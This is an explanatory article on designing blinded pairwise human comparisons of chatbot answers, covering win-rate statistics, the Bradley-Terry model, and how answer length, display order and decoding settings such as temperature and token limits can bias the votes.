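# Controlling for answer length and display order in blinded human comparisons of chatbot responses

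## What a blinded pairwise comparison measures

In a blinded pairwise comparison of chatbots, a person reads two answers to the same prompt, without knowing which system wrote which, and picks the better one. Researchers use this method to evaluate chatbots on requests that have no answer key, such as drafting an email or planning a trip. Developers use it to learn whether a new version of a model improves on the old one, and public leaderboards use it to rank rival models. Companies also train models on votes of this kind.

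A blinded pairwise comparison measures how often voters prefer one system's answers to another's. Votes can depend on an answer's length or its place on the screen as well as its quality, so a higher win rate does not necessarily mean better answers. Following one comparison from the prompt to the final count is the easiest way to see where these influences enter.

### From prompt to vote

Suppose a team has fine-tuned a chatbot by training an existing model further on examples chosen for some purpose. The team wants to know whether people prefer the fine-tuned model to the original, called the baseline. The study compares these two versions, which are called its conditions.

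The team first chooses its 400 prompts, and the win rate will depend on this choice as well as on the two models. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 and Llama-2-70b on 30 prompts from each of several topics, with a third model as judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53.3% of those on film recommendations.

Next, the team fixes the decoding settings, which control how a model generates text and include the maximum length, and generates one answer to every prompt under each condition. Software then hides the sources and places one answer on the left and the other on the right, ideally with an independent, even chance of either order for each prompt. A chatbot may still name itself in its answer, so Chiang and colleagues used keywords such as "GPT" and "Anthropic" to filter out conversations that revealed a model's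 identity.

The rater reads both answers and votes. Some studies allow ties, while others require the rater to pick one answer, which is called forced choice. The team then looks up which condition was on which side and counts the wins. This example uses forced choice with one vote per prompt, and the fine-tuned model wins 240 of the 400 votes.

Much of the evidence on how people vote comes from Arena, a public website that runs a version of this procedure. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was later called LMArena. Arena now reports more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries. Visitors write their own prompts, and the site draws two models to answer them. It reveals the models' names after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before then count towards the rankings. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven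 LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires a model to have at least 1,000 votes before the site lists it. It also lets a model's developer choose the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before the user's request, so a condition on Arena can be a model plus its instructions. The company behind the site earns its money by selling evaluations, including to the laboratories whose models it ranks.

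### Why researchers ask for a choice

Raters who only say which of two answers is better, without giving either a mark out of ten, can still provide a measure of how far apart the answers are in perceived quality. In 1927 the psychologist Thurstone described how to do this in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, for qualities that no ruler can measure, such as the excellence of a piece of handwriting. His method uses the fact that an observer shown the same two specimens on two occasions may prefer a different one each time. If the observer nearly always prefers the first specimen, the two must be far apart in perceived excellence, and if the preferences split almost evenly, they must be close together. The proportion of "better than" judgments therefore gives a distance on a scale. This form of the method does not allow "equal" judgments.

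Thurstone did not test choices against scores in that paper. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, gave a practical reason for using pairs, based on food tasting. When responses are subjective, people judge more easily with few samples in front of them, and their senses tire less. Chiang and colleagues chose pairwise votes for chatbots because they saw no easy way to make a large crowd of raters apply one grading scheme. One rater may give an answer a seven and a stricter rater may give it a five, but a strict rater is strict with both answers in a pair, so much of the strictness cancels out when they choose between them.

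The same holds for a standard that shifts over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models whose versions never changed. Voters could choose a side, declare a tie or mark both answers as bad, which is in effect an absolute score. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, so a score from 2023 did not mean the same thing as a score from 2024. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend during 2024. It had fallen in the first months of the data, when votes were few, so the stability is well established only for the later period.

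In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality, then asked 51 practising lawyers either to score the answers against a detailed checklist or to choose between them in pairs. The choices matched the intended order 66.9% of the time and the scores 54.2%. The median time was 1.92 minutes for a choice and 4.73 minutes for a score. But the answers meant to be better were also mostly longer. The team rewrote some of the weaker answers to be longer than the better ones and asked returning lawyers to judge 300 such pairs. They estimated that about two thirds of the choices' advantage over chance was associated with length. This doesn't prove that the lawyers erred, because length may be part of what makes a legal answer good, but it makes quick, consistent choices weaker evidence of careful reading.

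### What the vote records

A vote records which of two answers one person preferred on one occasion, not whether that answer was correct. Arena's *How It Works* invites visitors to decide which answer best fits their needs, which is a reasonable request but not the same as asking them to check facts.

Chiang and colleagues measured how far users' votes diverge from those of people who check the answers. They gave graduate students a random sample of blinded Arena comparisons between 2023 models. The students checked the answers against outside sources, spending three to five minutes on each comparison. They agreed with the original voters in 73% to 83% of cases, and with one another somewhat more often, in 79% of cases in one set of comparisons and 90% in the other. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the difference to ordinary users making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. The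 win rates also differed. Against the small model Llama-2-13b, GPT-4-Turbo won 81.2% of the original votes, but 89.4% and 86.9% of the two students' votes. Both sets of votes can be valid measures of preference, since the original voters read as users normally do, while the students had more time and a search engine.

Even the careful readers disagreed in a tenth to a fifth of cases. Chiang and colleagues found that many of the disputed prompts had no single right answer, so a reader could defend either choice. A study of such prompts can only report how preferences divide.

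### The win rate and its interval

The win rate is the share of comparisons in which a condition's answer is chosen, with a tie counted as half:

win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / comparisons

The fine-tuned model's win rate is 240/400, or 60%. A different 400 votes would have given a slightly different figure, and the 95% interval indicates the size of this variation. With no ties, each vote is like the toss of a weighted coin, so the standard error of the win rate is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 / 400, about 0.0245. Going 1.96 standard errors to either side gives an interval from 55.2% to 64.8%. If the team repeated the whole study many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the underlying win rate. The result is also well above chance. If raters had no preference, the expected count would be 200 wins with a standard deviation of 10, and 240 is four standard deviations above that.

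The calculation assumes that the votes are independent. If one rater supplies a hundred of the votes, or several votes are on the same prompt, they are not independent, and the true uncertainty is usually larger than the formula gives. For example, when Chen and colleagues allowed for shocks common to all votes in the same week, the standard error of their main estimate rose from 0.07 to 0.18.

With only two conditions the win rate is all one needs. With many, researchers usually turn to the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every condition a strength score and makes the chance of winning depend on the difference between two scores. If A has strength *a* and B has strength *b*, then

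P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Equivalently, the log-odds of A winning equal *a* − *b*. In the running example the odds are 240 to 160, or 1.5, so the difference in strength is the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.405. Putting this difference back into the formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−0.405)) = 1 / (1 + 0.667) = 0.60. Adding ten to both strengths would not change this result, because the formula depends only on the difference between them.

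The model is named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952, though the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had devised it for chess in the 1920s. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) shows that the model adds a rule that odds multiply. If A beats B at odds of 1.5 and B beats C at odds of 2, then A must beat C at odds of 3, which is 75% of the time. This rule lets a leaderboard compare chatbots that were never paired directly, but it is an assumption and can fail. Bradley reported that the model usually fitted his data on food and consumer goods well. Where it did not, he often found that one of the products had a characteristic the others lacked, which had perhaps swayed the choices.

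Arena publishes its scores on a stretched version of the scale, borrowed from chess, where a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one. In the week to November 22, 2026, the top two text models were Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, with 1527 points, and Gemini 4 Argon, with 1520, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The seven-point gap gives Carbon an expected win rate of 51% against Argon. IT之家 advises readers to treat gaps within the margin of error as ties.

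### Confounders and mediators

The interval from 55% to 65% leaves little doubt that raters in the example preferred the fine-tuned model's answers, but it doesn't show why. Suppose those answers were 50% longer than the baseline's. This could have happened in two ways.

In the first, someone on the team reused an old script for the baseline, and the script cut its answers off at 250 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), while the fine-tuned model could write up to 1,000. The limit is a confounder, a factor that affects the vote and differs between the conditions for reasons other than the condition itself. The 60% therefore combines the effect of the training with the effect of the different limits. Running the baseline again with the same limit would fix this.

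In the second case, both models ran under identical settings, but the fine-tuning examples were long and the model learned to write long answers. Length is now a mediator, a factor that the condition changes and that in turn changes the vote. The 60% figure is a correct answer to whether people prefer what the fine-tuned model writes, but it may be badly wrong as an answer to whether fine-tuning improved the content apart from making it longer. Holding length equal would address the second question instead of the first, so a team has to decide which of the two it is asking.

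The votes cannot distinguish these cases because the tally is 240 to 160 in both. The term "confounder" is also used loosely. *Does style matter?*, an August 2024 analysis by LMSYS, which then ran Arena, examines how length and formatting affect Arena's rankings. It treats length as a confounder but concedes that the definition is partly open to interpretation. LMSYS also pointed out that a model that writes out its reasoning step by step may produce answers that are both longer and better. Whether or not length is called a confounder, the observed votes combine the two effects.

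### Error that more votes do not remove

The uncertainty in the interval is random error from the chance selection of raters and prompts. The interval narrows as votes accumulate, but halving its width takes four times as many votes. At a win rate of 60%, it runs from about 57.6% to 62.4% with 1,600 votes and from about 59.5% to 60.5% with 40,000.

Systematic error pushes every repetition of the study in the same direction. Suppose the fine-tuned model's true win rate is 56% when position favours neither answer, but the team always shows its answer on the left, which adds four percentage points. The measured win rate will then approach 60% as votes accumulate. The confidence interval still includes the true 56% with 400 votes but excludes it with 40,000, so the extra votes only make the team more confident in the wrong figure.

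## Why raters tend to choose the longer answer

Length, like position, can cause systematic error, but it is harder to control for because a longer answer may also be better. The length effect is any change in an answer's chance of winning that is associated with its length, whatever the cause. Length bias is the part of that effect that does not come from the longer answer being more useful.

If raters in the running example chose the fine-tuned model's longer answers because they contained a warning or a worked example that the baseline's answers lacked, there is a length effect but no length bias. The effect is entirely bias if raters would have chosen the longer answers just as often with padding of the same length in place of that content.

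### Four possible causes

Raters may choose longer answers because they contain more useful information. A travel plan with opening hours and train times, for example, is longer and more useful than one without them. If this is the main cause, raters should prefer longer answers only when the extra words add useful information, and raters who read slowly should prefer them at least as much as those who skim.

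Raters may also treat length as a sign of effort or thoroughness, since they can see it before they start reading. If so, padding should win votes, especially when raters are in a hurry. In one experiment in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), people read explanations of three different lengths and judged how likely a language model's answer was to be correct. Longer explanations made them more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Similarly, in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people adopted a model's answer more often when it came with an explanation, whether the answer was right or wrong. One participant wrote that one-sentence answers "felt incomplete". Neither experiment asked people to choose between two answers, so they show that length can raise trust but don't measure how many votes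 it decides.

Another possible cause is that raters seldom check every claim. A longer answer has more chances to contain errors, but a rater who doesn't check sees the extra detail and misses the errors. If so, raters who don't check should prefer long answers with mistakes to short correct ones, and this preference should reverse among raters who do.

Finally, stronger models may happen to write longer answers, which then win because of their quality rather than their length. Training on human votes can produce this pattern. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), citing earlier research, such training greatly amplifies a slight preference for length in the votes. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, trained a small open model this way, and its answers became 32% longer on average. With GPT-4o as the judge, the trained model beat its earlier version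 on 50% of prompts, lost on 16% and tied on the rest. Longer answers would tend to win this comparison even if the judge cared only about other qualities that the training had improved. If this were the only cause of the length effect, the effect would disappear whenever one model wrote both answers.

These causes can act together, so researchers try to change an answer's length while keeping other things fixed. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes two tests for automated judges, one that pads an answer with filler and one that cuts a complete answer short. A judge that considers only length prefers the longer version in both tests. A judge that considers quality prefers the unpadded answer in the first test and the complete answer in the second. Researchers who only compare complete answers with truncated ones therefore cannot tell the two judges apart.

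### Making the weaker answer the longer one

The legal study by Yang and colleagues contains one of the most direct experiments on human raters. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the answers at three intended levels of quality (excellent, good and intermediate), so differences between models cannot explain the results. However, the answer meant to be better was also longer in 99.3% of the original pairs, and the median excellent answer was about twice as long as the intermediate answer to the same task. A lawyer who always picked the longer answer would have matched the intended order almost perfectly. The lawyers matched it far less often, so they were not simply picking the longer answer every time.

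The team reversed the lengths by keeping each excellent answer and having the model write a much longer version of the weaker one at the same intended level of quality. The target length was as many words above the excellent answer as the original weaker answer had been below it. If the excellent answer had *w*<sub>E</sub> words and the original weaker answer had *w*<sub>B</sub>, the target was 2*w*<sub>E</sub> − *w*<sub>B</sub>. For example, lengths of 1,500 and 1,000 words gave a target of 2,000. The team accepted the first complete output that was within 5% of the target and longer than the excellent answer.

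Twelve of the original lawyers returned and judged 300 of these pairs, with the two answers in random order. Each lawyer had already judged the same pair in its original form, so the excellent answer's win rates before and after the reversal are directly comparable.

| Comparison | Pairs | Win rate when the excellent answer was longer | Win rate when it was shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent against intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
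| Excellent against good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All pairs | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

The overall drop was 26.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 11.3 to 41.1. The lawyers had preferred the excellent answers by a wide margin, but after the reversal they preferred the answers the team had designed to be worse.

Yang and colleagues use a simple model to divide the original advantage into two parts:

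p(before) = 0.5 + Q + L

p(after) = 0.5 + Q − L

Here 0.5 is the win rate expected by chance, L is the advantage that goes with being longer, and Q is whatever else favours the excellent answer. Reversing the lengths changes the sign of L and leaves Q alone. Subtracting the second equation from the first removes Q, and adding them removes L:

L = (0.703 − 0.437) / 2 = 0.133

Q = (0.703 + 0.437) / 2 − 0.5 = 0.070

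The excellent answers' original win rate was 20.3 percentage points above chance. By this calculation, 13.3 of those points were associated with length and 7.0 were not. The length-balanced win rate, the rate expected if each side gave the longer answer equally often, is 50% plus the 7.0 points, or 57.0%.

The estimates are imprecise because only twelve lawyers took part. The 95% interval for L runs from 5.7 to 20.5 points, and the interval for Q runs from 0.7 to 13.2. Yang and colleagues attribute about two thirds of the original advantage to length, but the share could be anywhere from 44% to 94%. These ranges may be too narrow because the calculation allows for similarities among one lawyer's votes but not among votes on the same legal task.

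L is also not an estimate of length bias, as Yang and colleagues stress. A chatbot with 1,000 more words to fill may use some of them to discuss another clause or line of argument, making the new version better. L would then partly reflect that improvement. If the chatbot instead met its target by repeating itself, the new version would be worse, and L would understate how strongly length attracts votes. The statistical model also assumes that being longer helps the excellent answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. This assumption fails if a lawyer finds 1,500 words more useful than 1,000 but finds 2,000 tiresome.

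In the original pairs, the size of the length gap made no clear difference to how often lawyers chose the better answer. They chose it 64.0% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps (3 to 337 words) and 65.7% of the time in the quarter with the largest (962 to 3,171 words). The rates in the two middle quarters were 67.1% and 70.7%, and a statistical test found no trend. Yang and colleagues consider this compatible with lawyers responding more to which answer is longer than to how much longer it is. Lawyers would do so if they took length as a quick sign of thoroughness. If they were responding to useful content, more of it would presumably have a larger effect, at least until they had enough. By contrast, *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual evaluation, found that human preference for the longer answer grew with the gap and then fell once the gap passed 100 words.

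The time the lawyers took also suggests that they did some skimming. In half of the original pairs, the longer answer exceeded the shorter by about 600 words or more. At 250 words a minute, a lawyer could read only about 480 words in the median time of just under two minutes. Each lawyer saw the same answer in two different pairs, so some of the reading carried over, but few can have read everything closely. Yang and colleagues suggest that pairwise choices may be fast partly because raters take shortcuts such as favouring the longer text.

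### Adding words without adding content

The legal experiment leaves open whether the extra words were useful. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to add words that weren't useful. GPT-4o answered 100 one-sentence English questions from Arena, lengthened each answer under an instruction to change nothing else, and then shortened the long version again. Raters compared the lengthened version with the re-shortened one. Both were rewrites, so any awkwardness caused by rewriting should affect them equally.

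Three people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, judged each pair. They could declare a tie, and they had to explain their choice in writing. Eleven pairs ended in a tie or a three-way split, which left 89 with a majority for one version. The majority chose the longer version in only 30 of those 89 pairs (33.7%).

The preference was weaker than it looks, though. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate of 71.9%, counting a unanimous verdict as 1 and a two-to-one verdict as two thirds, so only 14 of the 89 verdicts were unanimous. Majority voting also exaggerates a slight preference. If each rater independently chose the longer version 39% of the time, a majority vote of three raters would choose it 34% of the time.

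Bharadwaj and colleagues gave the same kind of pairs to four reward models, which developers train to predict human votes. The reward models scored the longer version higher 60.1% of the time. A developer who used them in place of people would have reached the opposite conclusion about padding. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that some of the best later reward models overcorrect and penalise long answers.

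The human result counts against the idea that raters simply pick the longer answer, since the padded answers should then have won. Length could still influence raters as a sign of thoroughness. Padding is easy to notice in a short answer to a one-sentence question, and having to justify a choice in writing encourages careful reading. The rewriting may also have made the style worse, so raters may have disliked the phrasing more than the length. In the paper's example, a plain ten-word sentence about the benefits of exercise becomes 41 words long, and "strengthens muscles" becomes "muscular fortification through resistance training". The long version also adds a little real information, such as a recommended 30 minutes a day, so the comparison did not perfectly separate length from content.

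The two experiments had opposite results, but they used different kinds of text. The lawyers compared long professional documents, and the model had written the longer one from scratch with more room for analysis. The Prolific participants compared short texts in which the extra words were mostly filler. Both results make sense if raters prefer longer answers when the extra length adds useful content, or when they cannot easily tell whether it does.

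### Errors that raters miss

Readers cannot easily see factual errors. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) tested how raters weigh these errors against length. They chose 40 questions that needed no special expertise and had GPT-4 answer each one in twelve versions. Some versions were correct, while others contained factual, spelling or grammatical errors, and each kind was written at two lengths, about 100 words and about 50. The researchers reviewed all the answers and edited those that did not fit their description.

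A group of 377 crowd workers judged 5,280 comparisons, which covered every pair of versions in both display orders. The workers did not know the source of an answer and had to wait at least 20 seconds before submitting a vote. Twenty people with a master's degree or higher from an English-speaking country, whom Wu and Aji call experts, judged a sample of 200 of the comparisons. The table shows some of the scores on Arena's chess-style scale, with a starting value of 1,000.

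| Version of the answer | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Several major errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Several major errors, about 50 words | 937 | 832 |

The crowd workers ranked the long version with several major errors 55 points above the short, correct one, so the long version would be expected to win 58% of the time. Experts ranked the short, correct version 137 points higher, so for them it would be expected to win 69% of the time.

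Among crowd workers, halving the length of a correct answer lowered its score by 121 points, while adding several major errors to a long answer lowered it by only 66. For experts, the drops were 133 and 270 points. The two groups therefore valued length about equally in correct answers, although in Wu and Aji's tally of all votes the experts leaned towards longer answers less than any other judges. The clearest difference is that the experts noticed the errors and the crowd workers mostly did not, even though the errors were obvious. For example, one answer about coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", an invented combination of flute-playing and yoga.

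Wu and Aji then asked the same kinds of raters to judge accuracy separately from helpfulness and language. Even on accuracy, experts gave long correct answers 1180 points and short correct answers 1040, while crowd workers gave them 1056 and 963. Some raters may have counted an omission as an inaccuracy, but it seems that length can also make an answer look more accurate than it is. Experts preferred length more strongly on helpfulness, with 1208 points against 979. That preference is easier to defend, since a 100-word answer can offer more advice than a 50-word one.

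The expert figures are rough because some versions appeared in as few as 28 of the sampled comparisons. The researchers also planted the errors in answers from a 2023 model, so the experiment shows how raters treat errors, not how often current models make them. Still, the length effect remained even though one model wrote every version, as in the legal study, so stronger models' tendency to write more cannot fully explain it.

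### How the preference varies

The amount of detail people want depends partly on the question. Bu and colleagues expect people to want a fuller answer to a request to explain something as if to a five-year-old, and a direct answer to a question about what makes garlic spicy. They argue that no single correction for length can suit both. In their tests on WebGPT, a set of 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open questions, an ordinary reward model predicted 62.2% of the human choices. Two methods that suppressed the influence of length on every prompt lowered this to 59.1% and 57.9%. A model that learned how much weight to give length on each prompt reached 63.2%.

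Length therefore helps predict which answer people will choose, but the figures don't show whether they choose well or which questions call for long answers. Bu and colleagues classed a comparison as "length-sensitive" if the longer answer had won and "length-neutral" if the shorter one had, so a question about garlic would count as length-sensitive if one rater happened to pick the longer reply. Their analysis of four online forums, including ones on academic life, baking and legal advice, is better evidence that the topic matters, because the correlation between an answer's length and people's ratings differed from forum to forum.

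The preference also differs between groups of annotators working in different languages. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, collected human judgments on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. The annotators averaged 12 minutes on each pair and checked facts when they needed to. For overall quality, with ties counted as half, the longer answer's win rate was:

| Language | Win rate of the longer answer |
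|---|---|
| Hindi | 86.7% |
| French | 78.0% |
| Urdu | 68.5% |
| Yoruba | 63.9% |
| English | 60.9% |
| Spanish | 58.4% |
| Norwegian | 58.3% |

The annotators in this study did not skim, and they still preferred the longer answer in every language. This fits the explanation that longer answers often contain more useful content. The longer answer's average win rate across languages was lower when they judged only truthfulness (57.2%) or only safety (51.0%). But annotators declared ties on 72% of truthfulness judgments and 95% of safety judgments, and ties pull these averages towards 50%. Ties also affect the table. In Urdu, a third of the overall quality judgments were ties, compared with 2% in Hindi. The longer answer won roughly 78% of the Urdu pairs that had a winner, about the same as the French figure.

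Fifteen annotators covered all seven languages and only one labelled each pair, so the habits of one or two people can shape a language's result. The results therefore don't show that Hindi speakers like long answers more than Norwegian speakers do. Annotators also used the tie option very differently, calling 95.1% of the French pairs equally natural but only 2.5% of the Hindi pairs.

Answer length also depended on the model. In Hindi, GPT-4o-mini's answers averaged 298 words and the Claude model's averaged 125. If annotators preferred GPT-4o-mini's Hindi for some other reason, they would appear to prefer longer answers. Mikhailov and colleagues warn that the differences cannot be attributed to language alone. Twelve automated judges also assessed the same pairs. Averaged over languages and criteria, they chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time, compared with 60.2% for the humans.

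Education researchers have studied the same question in essay marking for much longer. Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?*, analysed 2,389 English essays that secondary-school students in Germany and Switzerland each wrote in 30 minutes. Trained raters scored the essays from 0 to 5. The students' English proficiency and background factors, such as gender and general cognitive ability, together explained 38% of the variation in scores. Adding word count raised this to 62%. The raters may have rewarded length for its own sake, but longer essays may also have shown writing skill that the proficiency measure missed. That measure consisted of school grades, reading and listening tests and the students' own view of their writing.

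Fleckenstein and colleagues then ran an experiment with 84 trainee teachers. They selected 45 of the essays so that long and short ones had the same scores from the trained raters, and each trainee marked nine. The trainees gave the short essays an average of 3.11 and the long ones 2.70. The gap was widest among the weakest essays, where short ones averaged 2.33 and long ones 1.49.

The trainees may have undervalued length, or the trained raters may have given longer essays extra credit. In the second case, a long essay with a score of 2 would be worse in other respects than a short essay with the same score, and the trainees may have noticed this. Fleckenstein and colleagues discuss both explanations and favour the first, because they find it implausible that inexperienced markers would be less biased than highly trained ones. The experiment cannot show which is correct, because its only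 measure of quality came from raters who may have been influenced by length. Studies of chatbots face the same difficulty, since measuring length bias requires a standard of usefulness that is not itself biased towards length.

### When choosing the longer answer is a mistake

Fleckenstein and colleagues call a preference for longer texts an "appropriate heuristic" if longer texts tend to be better and a "judgment bias" if they do not. In the original legal pairs, for example, always choosing the longer answer would nearly always have picked the one meant to be better, but after the reversal it would have picked the one meant to be worse every time.

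Raters may have learned from earlier chatbots that longer answers tend to be more thorough, which may have been true of those chatbots. If a company then trains a new model in a way that rewards length, the model can write more without being more thorough, and raters who still judge thoroughness by length will overrate it.

A reasonable test of a vote for the longer answer is whether the rater would still choose it after reading both answers in full and checking the claims that matter. A vote for the answer that recommends Floga fails, because a rater who looked the word up would find no such practice. A vote for a complete set of instructions over one that stops halfway passes. It is unclear whether many of the lawyers' votes would pass, because nobody has established whether the additional analysis in the longer documents was useful.

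The test also has to account for the user's request. Fleckenstein and colleagues point out that an argumentative essay needs room to develop its points, while people usually expect an e-mail to be concise. Even fully informed users can reasonably prefer different lengths. Someone with a cake already in the oven may want only the temperature, while someone learning to bake may want the reasons behind it. Paid raters may be more patient than either, because they are paid for the time they spend reading and users are not.

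To examine its own votes in this way, the team in the running example could take a sample of the 240 comparisons that the fine-tuned model won with a longer answer, have an editor remove everything a user would not miss, and show the trimmed answers to new raters alongside the baseline's. If a trimmed answer still wins, its content was probably enough to win the original vote. If many of the trimmed answers no longer win, the original raters were probably swayed by the extra words rather than the content.

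## Decoding settings and length matching when answers are generated

A team can trim the winning answers to check votes it has already collected. It can also act earlier, when the models generate their answers, by using the same decoding settings for both models or by making the two answers to each prompt similar in length. Using the same settings removes a confounder, but matching length can also remove a mediator, which changes what the votes measure.

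### How a chatbot generates text

A language model writes one token at a time. Given the prompt and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. One token in the vocabulary ends the answer, so an answer's length depends on when the software draws that token.

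The temperature setting changes how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. If a token has probability *p* at temperature 1, its probability at temperature *T* is

*p*<sup>1/*T*</sup> / (the sum of *p*<sup>1/*T*</sup> over all tokens)

Suppose an answer about a trip has reached the words "If it rains, visit the", and only three tokens can come next.

| Next token | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0.2 |
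|---|---|---|---|
| museum | 60% | 78.3% | 97.0% |
| aquarium | 30% | 19.6% | 3.0% |
| castle | 10% | 2.2% | 0.01% |

Top-p removes unlikely tokens before the draw. The software ranks the tokens by probability and keeps the shortest list whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. With top-p at 0.9 and temperature 1, it drops "castle" and keeps "museum" and "aquarium", whose chances become two thirds and one third.

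Temperature and top-p affect length only by changing the chance of drawing the end marker, and they can make an answer longer or shorter. A low temperature makes the answer more likely to stop where the marker is the most likely token, and less likely to stop where it isn't.

The token limit stops an answer at a set number of tokens, even in the middle of a sentence. The software applies this limit from outside the model, so lowering it usually cuts answers off without making the model write more concisely. A system prompt can change length directly, through an instruction to be brief, or as a side effect of other instructions.

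Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a reasoning-effort setting controls how much reasoning they write. According to Anthropic, the effort setting on its Claude models affects every token, including the visible text, so changing it may also change the length of the answers. GPT-5 models have a separate verbosity setting with low, medium and high levels, according to *TIP*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum.

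### What identical settings achieve

If the fine-tuned model and its baseline run with the same values for all of these settings, a difference in votes cannot come from a difference in settings. This prevents problems such as the old script cutting the baseline off at 250 tokens. Matching the settings doesn't make the answers equally long, because training shaped how much each model writes.

*CrisiLangs* (Gonella, Menini and Guerini, 2026) fine-tuned a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write public warnings about fires, floods and other emergencies in five languages. The prompt asked for a short message of at most 300 characters. With the same prompt and decoding settings, the original model's messages averaged 173 characters and the fine-tuned model's averaged 295. Both averages were within the limit, but the fine-tuned model wrote at about the length of its training messages,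 which averaged 307 characters.

When Gonella and colleagues added official emergency guidelines to the prompt, the original model's messages grew from 173 to 205 characters, although the requested maximum stayed at 300.

### When only the temperature differs

Gonella and colleagues also asked people to compare messages that differed only in temperature. They had trained one version of the model with the guidelines in its prompt and a plain version without them. For each version, raters saw three messages about the same event, generated at temperatures of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and chose the best without knowing the temperatures. In each language, one native speaker with experience in crisis communication judged 50 events per version and could skip an event if no message was acceptable.

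| Temperature | Times chosen, plain version | Times chosen, guidelines version | Share of all choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 146 | 132 | 57.3% |
| 0.4 | 62 | 71 | 27.4% |
| 0.6 | 41 | 33 | 15.3% |

Answers generated at the lowest temperature won the most votes in every language with both versions. A team that ran one model at a temperature of 0.2 and another at 0.6 could therefore mistake an effect of temperature for a difference between the models.

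The study's layout weakens this evidence, though. Raters were asked which column they preferred overall, which suggests that each temperature stayed in one column throughout. If so, the votes cannot separate the effect of temperature from that of position, and a rater who liked the first few messages in a column may have kept choosing it. Automatic scores, which position cannot affect, also rose as the temperature fell, but they reward wording close to a reference message, and low temperatures tend to produce such wording anyway. Emergency warnings also suit predictable language, whereas people judging short stories might well prefer a higher temperature.

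### When the same settings affect models differently

A shared token limit can affect one model much more than the other. Suppose both models in the running example have a limit of 400 tokens. The baseline's answers average 300 tokens, so most finish. The fine-tuned model's answers would average 450 without a limit, so many stop mid-sentence and raters mark them down. The team should raise the limit until almost no answer from either model reaches it. Discarding the truncated answers would be worse, because it would remove the prompts on which the fine-tuned model had the most to write.

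Equal token limits may allow different numbers of words. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Haiku 5.5 splits the same text into more tokens than Claude Haiku 4.5 does, so the same limit leaves it room for fewer words. Gonella and colleagues allowed 128 tokens per message and considered this sufficient, but their Bulgarian and German raters complained that some text was unfinished. The limit may have cut those messages short, or the model may have ended them too early.

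According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, hidden reasoning also counts towards the token limit, so a request with a small limit can end before the model has written any visible text. The software reports when a response stopped because it reached the limit, so a team can count such cases for each condition before showing anything to raters.

The same temperature can also suit one model better than another. The Greek rater preferred 0.2 to 0.4 by 37 votes to 2 with the plain version of the warning model, but by only 24 to 22 with the guidelines version. These are one person's choices, but they suggest that comparing the two versions at 0.4 might have favoured the guidelines version more than comparing them at 0.2. Some teams avoid choosing a common temperature by running each model at its developer's recommended settings. They should then describe each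 condition as a model together with its settings, because that is what they are comparing.

Teams often can't choose their decoding settings. Anthropic tells developers to omit temperature and top-p when they use Claude Fable 5.2. In the OpenAI forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a developer reports that trying to set GPT-5-nano's temperature to 0.1 returned an error message that the model supports only the default value of 1. In *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ran two open models at a temperature of 0.7 but had to leave GPT-5-mini at 1.0.

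According to *Options and Reasoning Effort*, part of the documentation for a Nette software library, Google's Gemini models ignore the temperature setting without raising an error. A team could therefore report that two models ran at a temperature of 0.2 when only one of them did.

Defaults can differ too. Claude Opus 5.5 runs at medium effort unless the developer changes it, while Claude Fable 5.2 runs at high. A team that compares them without setting the effort gives Fable 5.2 more room to reason. Setting both to "high" makes the settings match, but it doesn't guarantee that the models do the same amount of reasoning.

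### One answer per prompt

Even with fixed settings, a model can write a good answer on one run and a poor one on the next. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, the number of tokens can also vary a lot for the same prompt. If each model answers a prompt only once, a win on that prompt may be due to luck.

Over 400 prompts, the luck of which answers were sampled mostly averages out, and the usual confidence interval already accounts for it. This luck matters more when a team has few prompts and many raters. If 100 people vote on the same 50 pairs, the 5,000 votes show fairly precisely which of those answers people prefer, but they are much weaker evidence of which model would win if both generated new answers.

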